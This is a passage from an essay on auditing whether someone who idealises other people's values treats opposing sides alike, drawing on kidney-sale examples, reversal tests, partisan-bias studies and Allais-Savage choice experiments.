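Finally, the two subjects should be about equally consistent. Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction *muddle*, as in someone who would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but would complain if he didn't. A muddled subject leaves the builder more conflicts to settle, and so more chances to apply the builder's own views. The auditor can check consistency by asking each subject the same question in several forms and counting the contradictions.

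Matching two groups on test scores can leave them unequal in real knowledge, which is a well-known problem. Suppose opponents of sales average 5 out of 10 on the quiz and supporters average 7. If an auditor pairs opponents and supporters who scored 6, the chosen opponents beat their group's average and the chosen supporters fell below theirs, partly by luck. If 70% of the variation within each group reflects real knowledge, the true averages are about 5.7 for the chosen opponents and 6.3 for the chosen supporters. A second quiz would reveal this gap.

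### What to compare

Suppose the auditor finds 20 pairs, with opponents at 3 and supporters at 7, and the builder runs the same procedure on all 40 people. The averages in the table are invented.

| | Opponents of sales | Supporters of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| Share of factual claims that the builder asked the subject to back up | 70% | 30% |
| Arguments heard against the starting view | 8 | 4 |
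| Arguments heard for the starting view | 3 | 4 |
| Sessions before the builder stopped | 5 | 3 |

The opponents moved six times as far as the supporters. The average of the two revisions is (2.4 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.0, which measures the tilt towards the builder's side if the two groups deserved equal and opposite corrections. If the averages for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2 / √20, or about 0.27, so an average of 1.0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

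The auditor has to record the direction of each revision as well as its size. If a builder moved both groups up by 1.4, the revisions would be the same size in both groups, even though everyone had moved towards allowing sales.

The other rows help explain the tilt. Asking opponents for more evidence can be fair, since they may have made more doubtful claims, so the auditor should compare the builder's responses to claims of equal quality. The Cultural Cognition Project, an academic research group, describes confirmation bias as giving evidence more weight because it fits what you already believe. People who want accurate beliefs should weigh evidence by criteria that don't depend on what they already believe. A builder can write these criteria down beforehand, for example by agreeing to accept any follow-up study that traced at least 80% of its donors. The auditor then checks whether the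 builder waived the rule for supporters or added to it for opponents.

The auditor also needs to compare the strength of the arguments, because eight weak arguments may move someone less than one good one. Readers from both camps can rate each argument without knowing who heard it. The auditor can also have the builder repeat the procedure with new supporters, who hear eight opposing arguments over five sessions. If they move much further than 0.4, the first group's stability came partly from gentler treatment.

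A builder can bias a result by choosing when to stop interviewing a subject, even if every session is fair. Suppose an opponent's answers vary with her mood, so that she is equally likely to say 3 or 5 at each session, for an average of 4. A builder who stops at the first 5, or after three sessions if none comes, will report 5 seven times out of eight and 3 otherwise, for an average of 4.75. Fixing the number of sessions in advance prevents this. If the number wasn't fixed, the auditor can interview some subjects again and see whether their positions drift back.

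### The recognition test

A *recognition test* asks subjects what they think of the result, which none of these measures does. Someone explains the idealised position and the reasons for it to the subject, then asks whether she accepts it as a better-considered version of her own view. The explainer should not be the builder, who has an interest in persuading her.

A subject's answer can be rated using Yudkowsky's notion of distance, on a scale from ready agreement to incomprehension. A subject who understands the explanation and still rejects it needs a separate category, because Yudkowsky uses "long distance" only for blank incomprehension, not for outrage.

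The subject's acceptance is weak evidence if the procedure has already changed her mind, because people tend to approve of whatever changed them. The auditor should therefore also ask a panel of people who share her starting outlook but have not been through the procedure.

Research on the *ideological Turing test* offers a way to score the panel's answers. As PsyPost's *Can you think like your political opponent?* explains, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed that people who claim to understand an opposing view should be able to argue for it well enough to convince someone who holds it. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, tried this with 1,200 people in the UK, 200 from each side of three divisive topics. They wanted to measure open-mindedness without relying on people's descriptions of themselves. An auditor has the same reason to test what the builder wrote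 rather than ask the builder whether they understand opponents of kidney sales.

A 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, recounted by Econlib, suggests how to set a baseline. Students who were "hawks" or "doves" on the Vietnam War each wrote some statements that a typical hawk would endorse and some that a typical dove would. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements meant to represent their own side, and both groups rejected more of those written by the opposing side.

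An auditor can copy this comparison by having thoughtful opponents and supporters of sales each write idealised versions of their own side. Each side's panel then reads these mixed with the builder's versions. Suppose the opponents' panel accepts 70% of the versions from its own side and 40% of the builder's, while the supporters' panel accepts 80% and 75%. The builder's shortfall is 30 points for opponents and 5 for supporters, a difference of 25 points. If each percentage comes from 100 separate readers, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points.

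A good score is weak evidence that the builder understood the subjects. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the experimenters randomly assigned members of both parties to write 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans, so some had to pretend. Both sides produced convincing imitations. A builder could likewise write a fluent passage in Ruth's voice defending a conclusion she would never reach. The panel should therefore judge the conclusion and each step towards it separately from the style.

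A bad score on an ideological Turing test doesn't prove that the builder made a mistake. The test measures how well someone states a view that people already hold, but an idealisation may have good reason to depart from that view. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become in that time, and a panel of Fred's neighbours might reject them all.

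People can also criticise an argument and still move towards its conclusion. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They judged the research more harshly than other readers did, but their beliefs about their own risk still moved substantially towards its findings. So the auditor should ask what the subject believes after hearing the explanation, as well as whether she accepts the explanation.

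If opponents reject their idealised versions more often than supporters do, the auditor has a reason to look closely at how the builder treated the opponents. But the auditor has to compare revisions of similar size, since someone whom the builder moved by 2.4 points has more to object to than someone moved by 0.4.

### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to look for *status quo bias* without knowing the right answer. They define this bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

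A study of Californian electricity customers resembles a symmetry check. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the reliable kind. These results are reason to suspect that people's starting points influenced their answers, even if we don't know which combination is best.

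Bostrom and Ord illustrate their test with a proposal to raise human intelligence by a medically safe method:

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. The tester asks whether lowering it would also be bad. Most people who reject the increase will say yes.
3. These people are then claiming that the present level is a *local optimum*, better than anything slightly higher or lower. Very few values of a continuous quantity are local optima, so they need to explain why the present one should be.
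4. If they can't, the tester has reason to suspect status quo bias.

An audit can use the builder's own position in place of the status quo. The auditor then recruits subjects on both sides of that position, not just on both sides of the midpoint. Suppose a builder at 8 on the scale moves subjects who start at 7 up to 8 and subjects who start at 9 down to 8. The builder is then treating every departure from their own view as something that better thinking would correct. This may be right, but the builder should explain why careful reflection ends where they already stand.

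The subjects' starting views should be close to the builder's. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Suppose the builder's own view is at 8 on a numerical scale. A builder who moves people up from 0 and down from 10 may be claiming only that the best answer lies between those two points. But if the builder moves people up from 7 and down from 9, they are claiming that the best answer lies within a point of their own view.

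Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to answer the challenge, some more useful to a builder than others. The first appeals to evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. A builder could similarly describe a process that would have led them to a good answer, such as moving from 4 to 8 while reading the same studies as the subjects. Notes from that time would support the claim.

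Two other answers are that change is risky and that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person. A builder could give either as a reason to keep revisions small, but it would apply equally to subjects the builder agrees with and subjects the builder rejects. The remaining answer is that switching can be expensive. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement for this reason, even if metric is better. This answer has no obvious counterpart in an audit, since writing down a different position takes almost no effort.

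To deal with transition costs, Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test*. In their example, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe gene therapy would permanently make up the loss. It seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Almost nobody would add more poison to stop this, which suggests that the higher level was desirable from the beginning.

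An auditor can compare subjects who reach the same position by different routes. Suppose the builder moves Ruth from 3 to 6 and stops. The auditor then finds a second subject who is already at 6, for the same reasons the builder attributes to the idealised Ruth. If the builder moves this subject to 8, the builder needs to explain why Ruth's reflection was complete at 6 and the second subject's was not.

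Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believe. An audit should also use the test cautiously because it relies on a coincidence being unlikely, and a builder who has studied kidney sales for years has a better than random chance of being near the best answer. Convergence on the builder's view therefore justifies asking for an explanation, but is not enough by itself to justify a finding of bias.

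### When one side deserves more correction

A builder who moved opponents six times as far as supporters can argue that the opponents were wrong about more things. Matching weakens this defence but doesn't remove it, because the quiz may have missed some errors, and one serious error about surgical deaths can matter more than several trivial ones.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about political bias. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Both groups judged it more favourably when it suited them, and to about the same degree. In a version of the paper by Ditto, Liu and Clark, the bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.248 for liberals and 0.247 for conservatives.

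In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) replied that the original researchers' choices of issues and materials tended to hide differences between the two groups. They also argued that the pattern was not irrational, and that discussing bias without standards of accuracy and consistency is incoherent. In their view, good habits of reasoning are currently more common among American liberals. A builder could likewise argue that if one side of the kidney sales debate is less accurate, a good procedure should revise that side's views more.

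An auditor can accept the complaint that matching materials hides differences between the two camps, because they want to know how the builder treats comparable people, not which camp reasons better.

The point about accuracy is harder to answer. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) respond that two groups can disagree because they process the same information differently or because they have received different information, and knowing which group is right doesn't reveal which explanation is correct. They add that it is rational for people's earlier beliefs to affect what they conclude from new evidence, but much less rational to let those beliefs settle how good the evidence is, because then contrary evidence could never change anyone's mind. They therefore excluded studies that measured only people's general attitudes after they saw the evidence. In one study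 they included, people accepted a ballot mark as a valid vote when it favoured their own candidate and rejected the same mark when it favoured the opponent.

This distinction shows that, in a symmetry check, the builder can more easily defend differences in how much the subjects' views are revised than differences in the evidence demanded of them. A revision is a change in a general attitude, so differences in what the subjects knew can easily explain it. A demand for evidence is more like the ballot mark. If the builder accepts a small study from a supporter but dismisses an equally small one from an opponent, the opponent's errors on other matters don't justify the different treatment.

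Even then, the builder may have a reason other than political preference. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experimenters who switch a study's result from welcome to unwelcome often change other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the result fits what participants already believed. A builder who has read thirty good studies in which paid donors stayed healthy has some reason to check a thirty-first that found the opposite more carefully, whatever the builder would like to be true. The auditor can reduce this problem by testing the builder on claims the builder has read nothing about.

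In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues calculated how far each person should have changed their beliefs in response to new evidence. They asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal would be correct two-thirds of the time. Later they judged the statements again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the unbiased second answer for each starting belief. Participants show bias if they go beyond that answer when the signal is politically welcome, or stop short of it when the signal is unwelcome.

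Suppose Ruth thinks it 30% likely that most paid donors are healthy after ten years, and Daniel thinks it 70% likely. A source that is right two-thirds of the time reports that it is true. For Ruth, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.3 × 2/3) / (0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3) ≈ 46%

The same formula gives 82% for Daniel. Ruth should move by 16 points and Daniel by 12, so this difference is not bias. But if the builder's idealised Ruth were 60% sure, she would have moved 14 points too far.

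The calculation requires evidence whose reliability is known. Tappin and colleagues used one-word signals partly because verbal arguments are hard to fit into such a design. Nobody has a formula for how far a moral argument should shift Ruth's views.

### Correcting the facts first

In a full idealisation, the auditor can separate the factual part of each revision from the rest:

1. People from both camps agree on a list of relevant facts and on the evidence for each. They leave out claims that they cannot agree on.
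2. An independent interviewer tests every subject on the list, corrects errors using the same materials for everyone, and records each subject's new position.
3. The builder runs the procedure from that new position.
4. The auditor compares the *remaining revision*, which is the change from the corrected position to the idealised one.

*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* gives some support for this approach. It reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, such as a party's endorsement, while thinking harder by itself did not. Giving subjects the facts may therefore work better than telling them to think harder.

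Suppose the 40 subjects had gone through these steps and had ended in the same places as before:

| | Opponents of sales | Supporters of sales | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after factual correction | +1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Remaining revision | +0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total revision | +2.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Errors of fact account for 0.6 of the original tilt of 1.0, so the builder's defence was largely correct. If the pairs vary as much as before, the remaining 0.4 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The auditor would need about 70 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt of that size.

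Some of the remaining revision may also be justified, because the opponents may have reasoned badly from correct facts. The builder should have to identify the faults in reasoning that justify the extra 0.4. Coders who don't know the builder's views can then check whether the supporters had similar faults that the builder didn't correct.

The list of facts can be slanted. If it contained many facts about successful transplants and few about donors' later health, learning it would push everyone towards allowing sales, and the auditor would mistake that shift for people correcting their errors. Agreement between the camps makes a slanted list less likely, but the auditor should still report the original 1.0 alongside the 0.4.

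### Whether equal treatment is neutral

Someone could accept these measurements and still ask why a builder should treat the two sides alike. If kidney sales exploit the poor, hearing their supporters just as patiently as their opponents gives a harmful view the same standing as a sound one. On this objection, the auditor is imposing equal treatment as a value. Baron and Jost, quoted by Ditto and colleagues, express a related worry when they find it "more than a little bewildering" that social psychologists are moving towards moral relativism while authoritarian conservatism is growing.

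Ditto and colleagues answer that they claim a psychological equivalence, not a moral one. An auditor can likewise use a symmetry check without assuming that supporters and opponents have equally good views or that their revisions should match. The builder only has to apply the same rules to both groups and justify any difference by something other than the side a subject is on.

A builder who is certain about kidney sales may still see no reason to accept this demand. A better reply is that equal treatment follows from what the builder claims to be doing. An idealisation of Ruth tries to find out what she would value under stated better conditions, and the builder's opinion of her view is not one of those conditions. Builders who demand more evidence from Ruth because they think her view is wrong are arguing with her. That may be worth doing, but they can't present the outcome as hers. Builders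 who openly set out to convert people can ignore the requirement, as long as they don't call the result their subjects' idealised values.

People across the political spectrum also seem to recognise the standard. Ditto and colleagues showed 401 Americans one of four examples of unequal judgement, such as rating a study's methods more highly when the study supports one's own politics. More than 90% of those who saw each example called it bias, and the answers did not differ by ideology. Popular agreement can't show that the standard is correct, but it makes the standard harder to dismiss as the auditor's private preference.

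The objection applies more strongly to the choice of pairs. On Ruth's scale, 3 and 7 are mirror images because the midpoint is 5, but nothing about kidney sales makes 5 the neutral position. If the scale extended to an unregulated market in every organ, the regulated market now at 8 might fall at 5, and its supporters would count as moderates. The auditor should ask people from both camps to approve the pairs and publish any they disagree on.

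Auditors may also prefer to find that the builder treats both sides equally. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards finding equivalence would be as much of a problem as a bias against either group. An auditor who keeps replacing pairs until the tilt disappears would have this bias, so the pairs and the list of facts should be final before the builder starts work.

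## A tested case: idealising choices under risk

Ruth's and Daniel's revisions are invented, but decision researchers have tried something close to idealisation on real people since the 1960s. They ask people to choose between gambles, show them a principle of rational choice or an argument about one, and let them choose again. The first choices represent the starting values, the final choices represent the idealised values, and the researcher who decides what people see is the builder. Experts disagree about which final choices are right, as they do about kidney sales.

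### What Allais and Savage disagreed about

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage some hypothetical choices between gambles. In a common version of the problem, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and each option pays as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
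| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

You choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many people pick A and D. This violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect your choice between them. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you cover the column for those tickets, the two choices become identical, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C.

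Algebra gives the same answer. Savage's theory values an option by multiplying the worth of each prize, u, by its probability and adding the results. Preferring A to B then means that u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), which simplifies to:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring D to C means that 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), which simplifies to:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

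No values of u satisfy both lines.

Savage broke his own principle in Paris. He later thought it over, reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais considered the original pattern reasonable. Option A makes you a millionaire for certain, and you may sensibly refuse to give that up for even a small risk of winning nothing. With C and D you will probably win nothing anyway, so you may as well try for the larger prize. According to Mongin (2017), Allais meant his example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not only a report of how people behave.

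A builder who agrees with Savage will therefore expect reflection to remove the violations, while one who agrees with Allais will expect many of them to remain after reflection.

### The first attempts

MacCrimmon (1968) examined several principles of this kind in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*. He gave people choices designed to make them break the principles, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. At the time, many theorists believed that people broke the principles only because they misunderstood them.

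A face-to-face discussion puts pressure on subjects, who may change an answer out of embarrassment when an expert on decisions tells them they have broken a rule. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) criticises the early studies for letting the experimenter guide the revisions, and for using small samples with little or no payment. These discussions would also be hard to audit, because the experimenter can press one person for an hour and let another go after a minute.

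In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with prepared arguments. Each of their 29 subjects read an argument against their own choices, so those who had broken the sure-thing principle got a case for Savage's position, and those who had followed it got a case for Allais's. Few people changed their minds, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The design treats both camps alike, as a symmetry check requires a builder to do. But the choices were hypothetical, and with 29 people a share near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

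Slovic and Tversky also suggested that the more deeply people understand a sound principle, the more they tend to follow it. This became known as the *understanding/acceptance principle*. If it is true, an auditor could decide between Savage and Allais by checking which of them the people with the best understanding agree with. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Stanovich and West (1999) applied the idea to several well-known reasoning tasks. They ran an experiment, and they also compared people to see whether those more inclined to reflective thought gave the answers that the accepted theories recommend.

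Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, doubts that the principle can settle a dispute between rival theories. Allais could have told Savage that he understood Savage's theory but didn't accept it.

Mongin (2019) recommends a related method, which some of Allais's followers tried in the 1970s. Researchers collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, use these to identify a group of rational subjects, and give special weight to the rules that group endorses. This is more informative than counting choices, but somebody has to decide which subjects count as rational. If they decide by using a test of understanding that asks people to apply the sure-thing principle, those who reject the principle may fail, and the remaining subjects will endorse it.

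### Letting people choose the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted subjects to supply the advice themselves. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, and three stages:

1. Participants saw six standard rules of rational choice, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule they decided whether to let it make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or to make the choice themselves.
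2. They chose between lotteries that earlier research had found likely to provoke violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Under one rule, *independence*, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. About 83% of participants selected this rule, and 75% of those then broke it. When they saw the 96 resulting conflicts, they changed their lottery choices in 34% of cases, dropped the rule in 16%, and kept both the rule and the conflicting choices in 47%.

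Across all six rules, participants changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising. In their 2019 working paper, they had made the stronger claim that most violations in the sample were mistakes.

Later researchers reached different conclusions by making different decisions about analysis and design. Nielsen and Rehbeck had compared the standard rules with deliberately unattractive opposites, to check that people were not simply obeying any rule they had selected. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. For only two of the six rules were participants reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than its opposite, and independence was not one of the two. This was not visible in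 the average over all six rules.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by contrast. They also displayed the lotteries so that possible regret was easier to see, and let everyone revise their choices, whether or not they had selected the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional.

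The contrast is sharpest for *branch independence*, the rule that matches Allais's example exactly. Under this rule, replacing the result that two options share, such as the prize on tickets 12–100, should not change your preference between them. Nielsen and Rehbeck observed 22 conflicts with this rule, and participants never responded by just dropping it. Herweg and colleagues found that more people broke it intentionally than by mistake.

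These studies also differed in their participants, their lotteries and their definition of a mistake, so they do not amount to a builder swap. But one difference in design clearly matters to an auditor. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, so the revision figures leave out anyone who shared Allais's view and rejected the rule from the start.

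### Two arguments and 147 people

The economists Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. Participants made 30 choices between lotteries. Two of these choices tested the sure-thing principle, and in both, tickets 26–100 paid the same whichever lottery a person chose. Each participant then saw their two choices again, read the argument against them, and chose a second time.

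| First choices | Argument shown | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 broke the principle | Savage's | 32 | 28 |
| All 147 | | 86 | 61 |

Sixty-five people changed sides, but the number who followed the principle only went from 87 to 86. An auditor who looked only at the totals might think the arguments had no effect.

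Suppose a builder who agrees with Savage gives Savage's argument only to the 60 people who broke the principle. Of these, 32 change their minds, so the builder adds them to the 87 who already complied and reports that 119 of 147 people, or 81%, follow the principle on reflection. Another builder, who agrees with Allais, gives only Allais's argument, and only to the 87 who complied. After 33 of them change their minds, this builder reports 54 of 147, or 37%. Both builders can truthfully say that every subject chose freely and for real money.

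The gap of 44 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance does not explain it. But the gap depends on the assumption that people would have kept their original choices if they had seen no argument. Humphrey and Kruse had no group that chose again without seeing an argument, so their data cannot test this.

If everyone had the same probability of switching without an argument, the gap would shrink by that many percentage points. At 10%, the builder on Savage's side would lose about 9 of the original 87 and report 75%. The builder on Allais's side would gain 6 of the 60 and report 41%. The gap would then be 34 points.

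Unprompted switching may also favour Savage's theory. Herweg and colleagues cite several studies in which people who merely reconsidered their choices tended to become more consistent with it. If 20% of the 60 violators would have switched to complying anyway, and nobody would have switched the other way, the builder on Allais's side would report 66 people, or 45%, while the other builder would still report 81%.

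The arguments did reduce one kind of violation, a change that both builders could welcome. People can break the principle in Allais's direction, by choosing the safer lottery first and the riskier one second, or in the opposite direction, which nobody has defended. The two patterns were about equally common at first. Savage's argument led 16 people to abandon the undefended pattern, and only 2 people who had followed the principle switched to it. Afterwards, 50 people chose as Allais recommended and 11 chose the opposite way. But reflection did not settle the dispute between Savage's position and Allais's.

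Even with the full data, a builder has some choice about what to emphasise. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from following the principle to his pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But 87 people read Allais's argument, so it persuaded 36% of its readers. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern and read Savage's argument, which therefore persuaded between 38% and 48% of them. Allais's argument converted more people but a slightly smaller share of its readers, so an auditor should ask for both the count and the rate.

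### How much of the switching was obedience

Some participants may have switched to please the experimenter, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Humphrey and Kruse told participants that they did not have to follow the economists' views and that there were no right answers. They also paid participants according to their choices, so anyone who switched out of politeness risked receiving a lottery they did not want.

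They offer two further reasons to think that demand effects do not explain the switching. One is that people who simply obeyed whatever they read would have switched equally often after either argument, but 53% of those who read Savage's argument came to follow the principle, while only 36% of those who read Allais's adopted his pattern. Obedience therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part of it, because it could account for 30 percentage points of each figure without changing the difference between them.

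The other, stronger reason comes from an earlier experiment by Kruse, in which some people read only an argument against their choices and others also read an argument for them. The two groups were about equally likely to switch. If people had switched because they were following the only advice they were given, fewer should have switched after reading both arguments.

The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study offer a more direct measure. One reverses independence, so that after the mixing you must prefer the lottery you had rejected. There is little reason to accept this rule, so anyone who changes their choices to fit it is probably confused or following rules for their own sake. In the laboratory, only 14% of participants selected it. In an online follow-up with 500 people, 25% did, and they changed conflicting choices to fit it in 31% of cases, the same rate as for the genuine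 independence rule.

In the online sample, subtracting the response to the absurd rule from the response to the real one leaves nothing. This doesn't prove that nobody sincerely accepted independence, since different people may have selected the two rules. But without the comparison, a builder could have presented the whole 31% as considered agreement.

The same online study makes it harder to use better thinkers' choices to decide which answer is right. Among people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking, 36% changed their lotteries to satisfy independence and 17% dropped the rule. Those who scored above average split about evenly, with 27% changing their lotteries and 30% dropping the rule.

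### Whether there is a rational self to uncover

A builder who reports 81% as what people really prefer has to treat the remaining choices as errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach in economics, which they call preference purification. It treats departures from standard theory as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have preferred after reasoning correctly. They object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its wishes.

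The experiment with 147 people gives the objection some support. If correct reasoning always led to the sure-thing principle, a short argument should not have drawn 33 people away from it. A defender can reply that Allais's argument is bad and misled them, but that reply assumes Allais was wrong, which is the question in dispute.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the criticism, and Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replaces the inner agent with *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. Purified preferences are then the person's own preferences, made coherent. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but the builder still has to say what coherence requires. Someone who values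 certainty for its own sake can choose A and D without feeling conflicted, and the sure-thing principle is a requirement of coherence only if Savage was right.

A builder might instead remove only random slips, but that would not eliminate the pattern Allais defended. *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, separates noise from preference under fairly weak assumptions and finds a systematic preference for choices like A and D. This finding does not refute Savage, because people might still give up a stable preference after reflection.

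Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure seems better because it corrects people only by rules they selected. Yet in nearly half the conflicts over independence, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Tiredness may explain part of this, since participants tended to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end. Other participants may want the rule in general but an exception in this case. The record doesn't show which attitude should give way, just as it doesn't for Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want that. A builder should report such cases as unresolved and say how many there are, because assigning them all to one side could change the result.

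### From lotteries to moral values

The experiments support the warning that a subject's agreement after moral reflection can depend heavily on which argument the builder supplied. If a team reports that 81% of people would allow kidney sales after careful thought, an auditor should ask what the figure would have been if they had read the best argument on the other side. The team can find out by copying Slovic and Tversky's design. One group reads the strongest case for sales and another reads the strongest case against, each written by people who believe it. A third group answers again without reading anything, which provides the comparison that Humphrey and Kruse lacked.

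The size of the gap does not carry over to Ruth's case. Few participants could have held a firm view on the sure-thing principle before the session, which lasted at most 45 minutes. Convictions about selling organs are often older and more important to the people who hold them, so one page of argument would probably change fewer of them. But a builder who worked with Ruth for a month would have many more chances to influence her, and the experiments give no estimate of their combined effect.

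Moral conflicts are also harder to identify. Anyone can tell from two choices whether a participant broke the sure-thing principle, even if they think the principle is wrong. But whether Ruth contradicts herself by allowing the sale of plasma and opposing the sale of kidneys depends on which differences between them matter, and the builder must judge that before any argument begins. Demand effects may also be a bigger problem with Ruth, because she loses nothing by politely agreeing with a builder about the law, whereas researchers can pay participants according to the lotteries they choose.

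One one-sided builder could have reported 81% and another 37%. Humphrey and Kruse used both arguments, and nobody measured how often researchers who agree with Savage or Allais leave out the other side. The gap therefore measures how far a builder could move the result through a single decision, while β measures how far builders' views actually move it.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron would object to using such experiments to settle what is rational. He argues that standards should come from philosophical debate, because a standard drawn from people's behaviour cannot be used to identify their biases. The objection applies at least as strongly to morality, where persuading most people of a view does not make it right. Baron's objection counts against a builder who cites the 81% as proof that Savage was correct. An auditor can accept the objection and still use the comparison, because the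 44 points measure how much the reported result depends on the argument supplied, whichever side is right.

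## Giving the same subjects to different builders

Yudkowsky asks the programmers of a very powerful AI to "act as you would wish another to act in your shoes". He then answers an objection people raise on behalf of Dennis, an imagined man who thinks fairness requires that he own the world. He replies that even a completely selfish person has no reason to side with Dennis. They would like the programmers to give them the world instead, but they cannot put their own name in place of Dennis's, so the best general advice they can give the programmers is to ignore such claims.

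Under the rule, a builder imagines a swap, which easily exposes a demand that names a particular person. The rule is less useful against a builder who favours kidney sales and wants to discount disgust. That builder can sincerely wish that an opponent of sales in the same situation would discount disgust too, because doing so raises Ruth's position whoever does it. The imagined opponent follows the builder's own procedure, whereas a builder swap uses a real opponent, who may treat disgust quite differently.

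### The design

The auditor chooses a set of subjects and gives the same raw material about them to builders with opposed views. Each builder idealises every subject's values without contacting the other builders, and later repeats some of the work.

Every builder has to work from the same material because the first idealisation would change the subject. If one builder spends a month showing Ruth films about dialysis, she will have changed by the time the next builder meets her. A neutral interviewer should therefore question each subject once and give every builder the same transcript. The builders can submit questions beforehand, and the interviewer should ask all of them. Each builder then works out from the transcript what Ruth would value after idealisation.

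Giving both builders the same transcripts misses anything a builder does to subjects in person, such as pressing some of them harder than others. To include those effects, the auditor can randomly divide a larger group of subjects between the two builders and compare the average results. This comparison is less precise because differences between subjects no longer cancel. If results vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 2 and each builder has 50 subjects, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/50) = 0.4. If both builders worked from transcripts of the same 50 people, with the same true gap for everyone and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each result, the standard error would be 0.1.

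Builders that see each other's work can agree because they copied it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents (language models that can write and run their own code) analyse the same stock market data. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output. In the main experiment, agents first received written criticism from other agents, which left the spread of their estimates almost unchanged. They then read the five top-rated reports, and their estimates moved much closer together, largely because they imitated those reports.

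To measure noise, the auditor gives each builder some of the same transcripts again several weeks later, with new names and rearranged details so that the builder doesn't answer from memory.

### Splitting the variation

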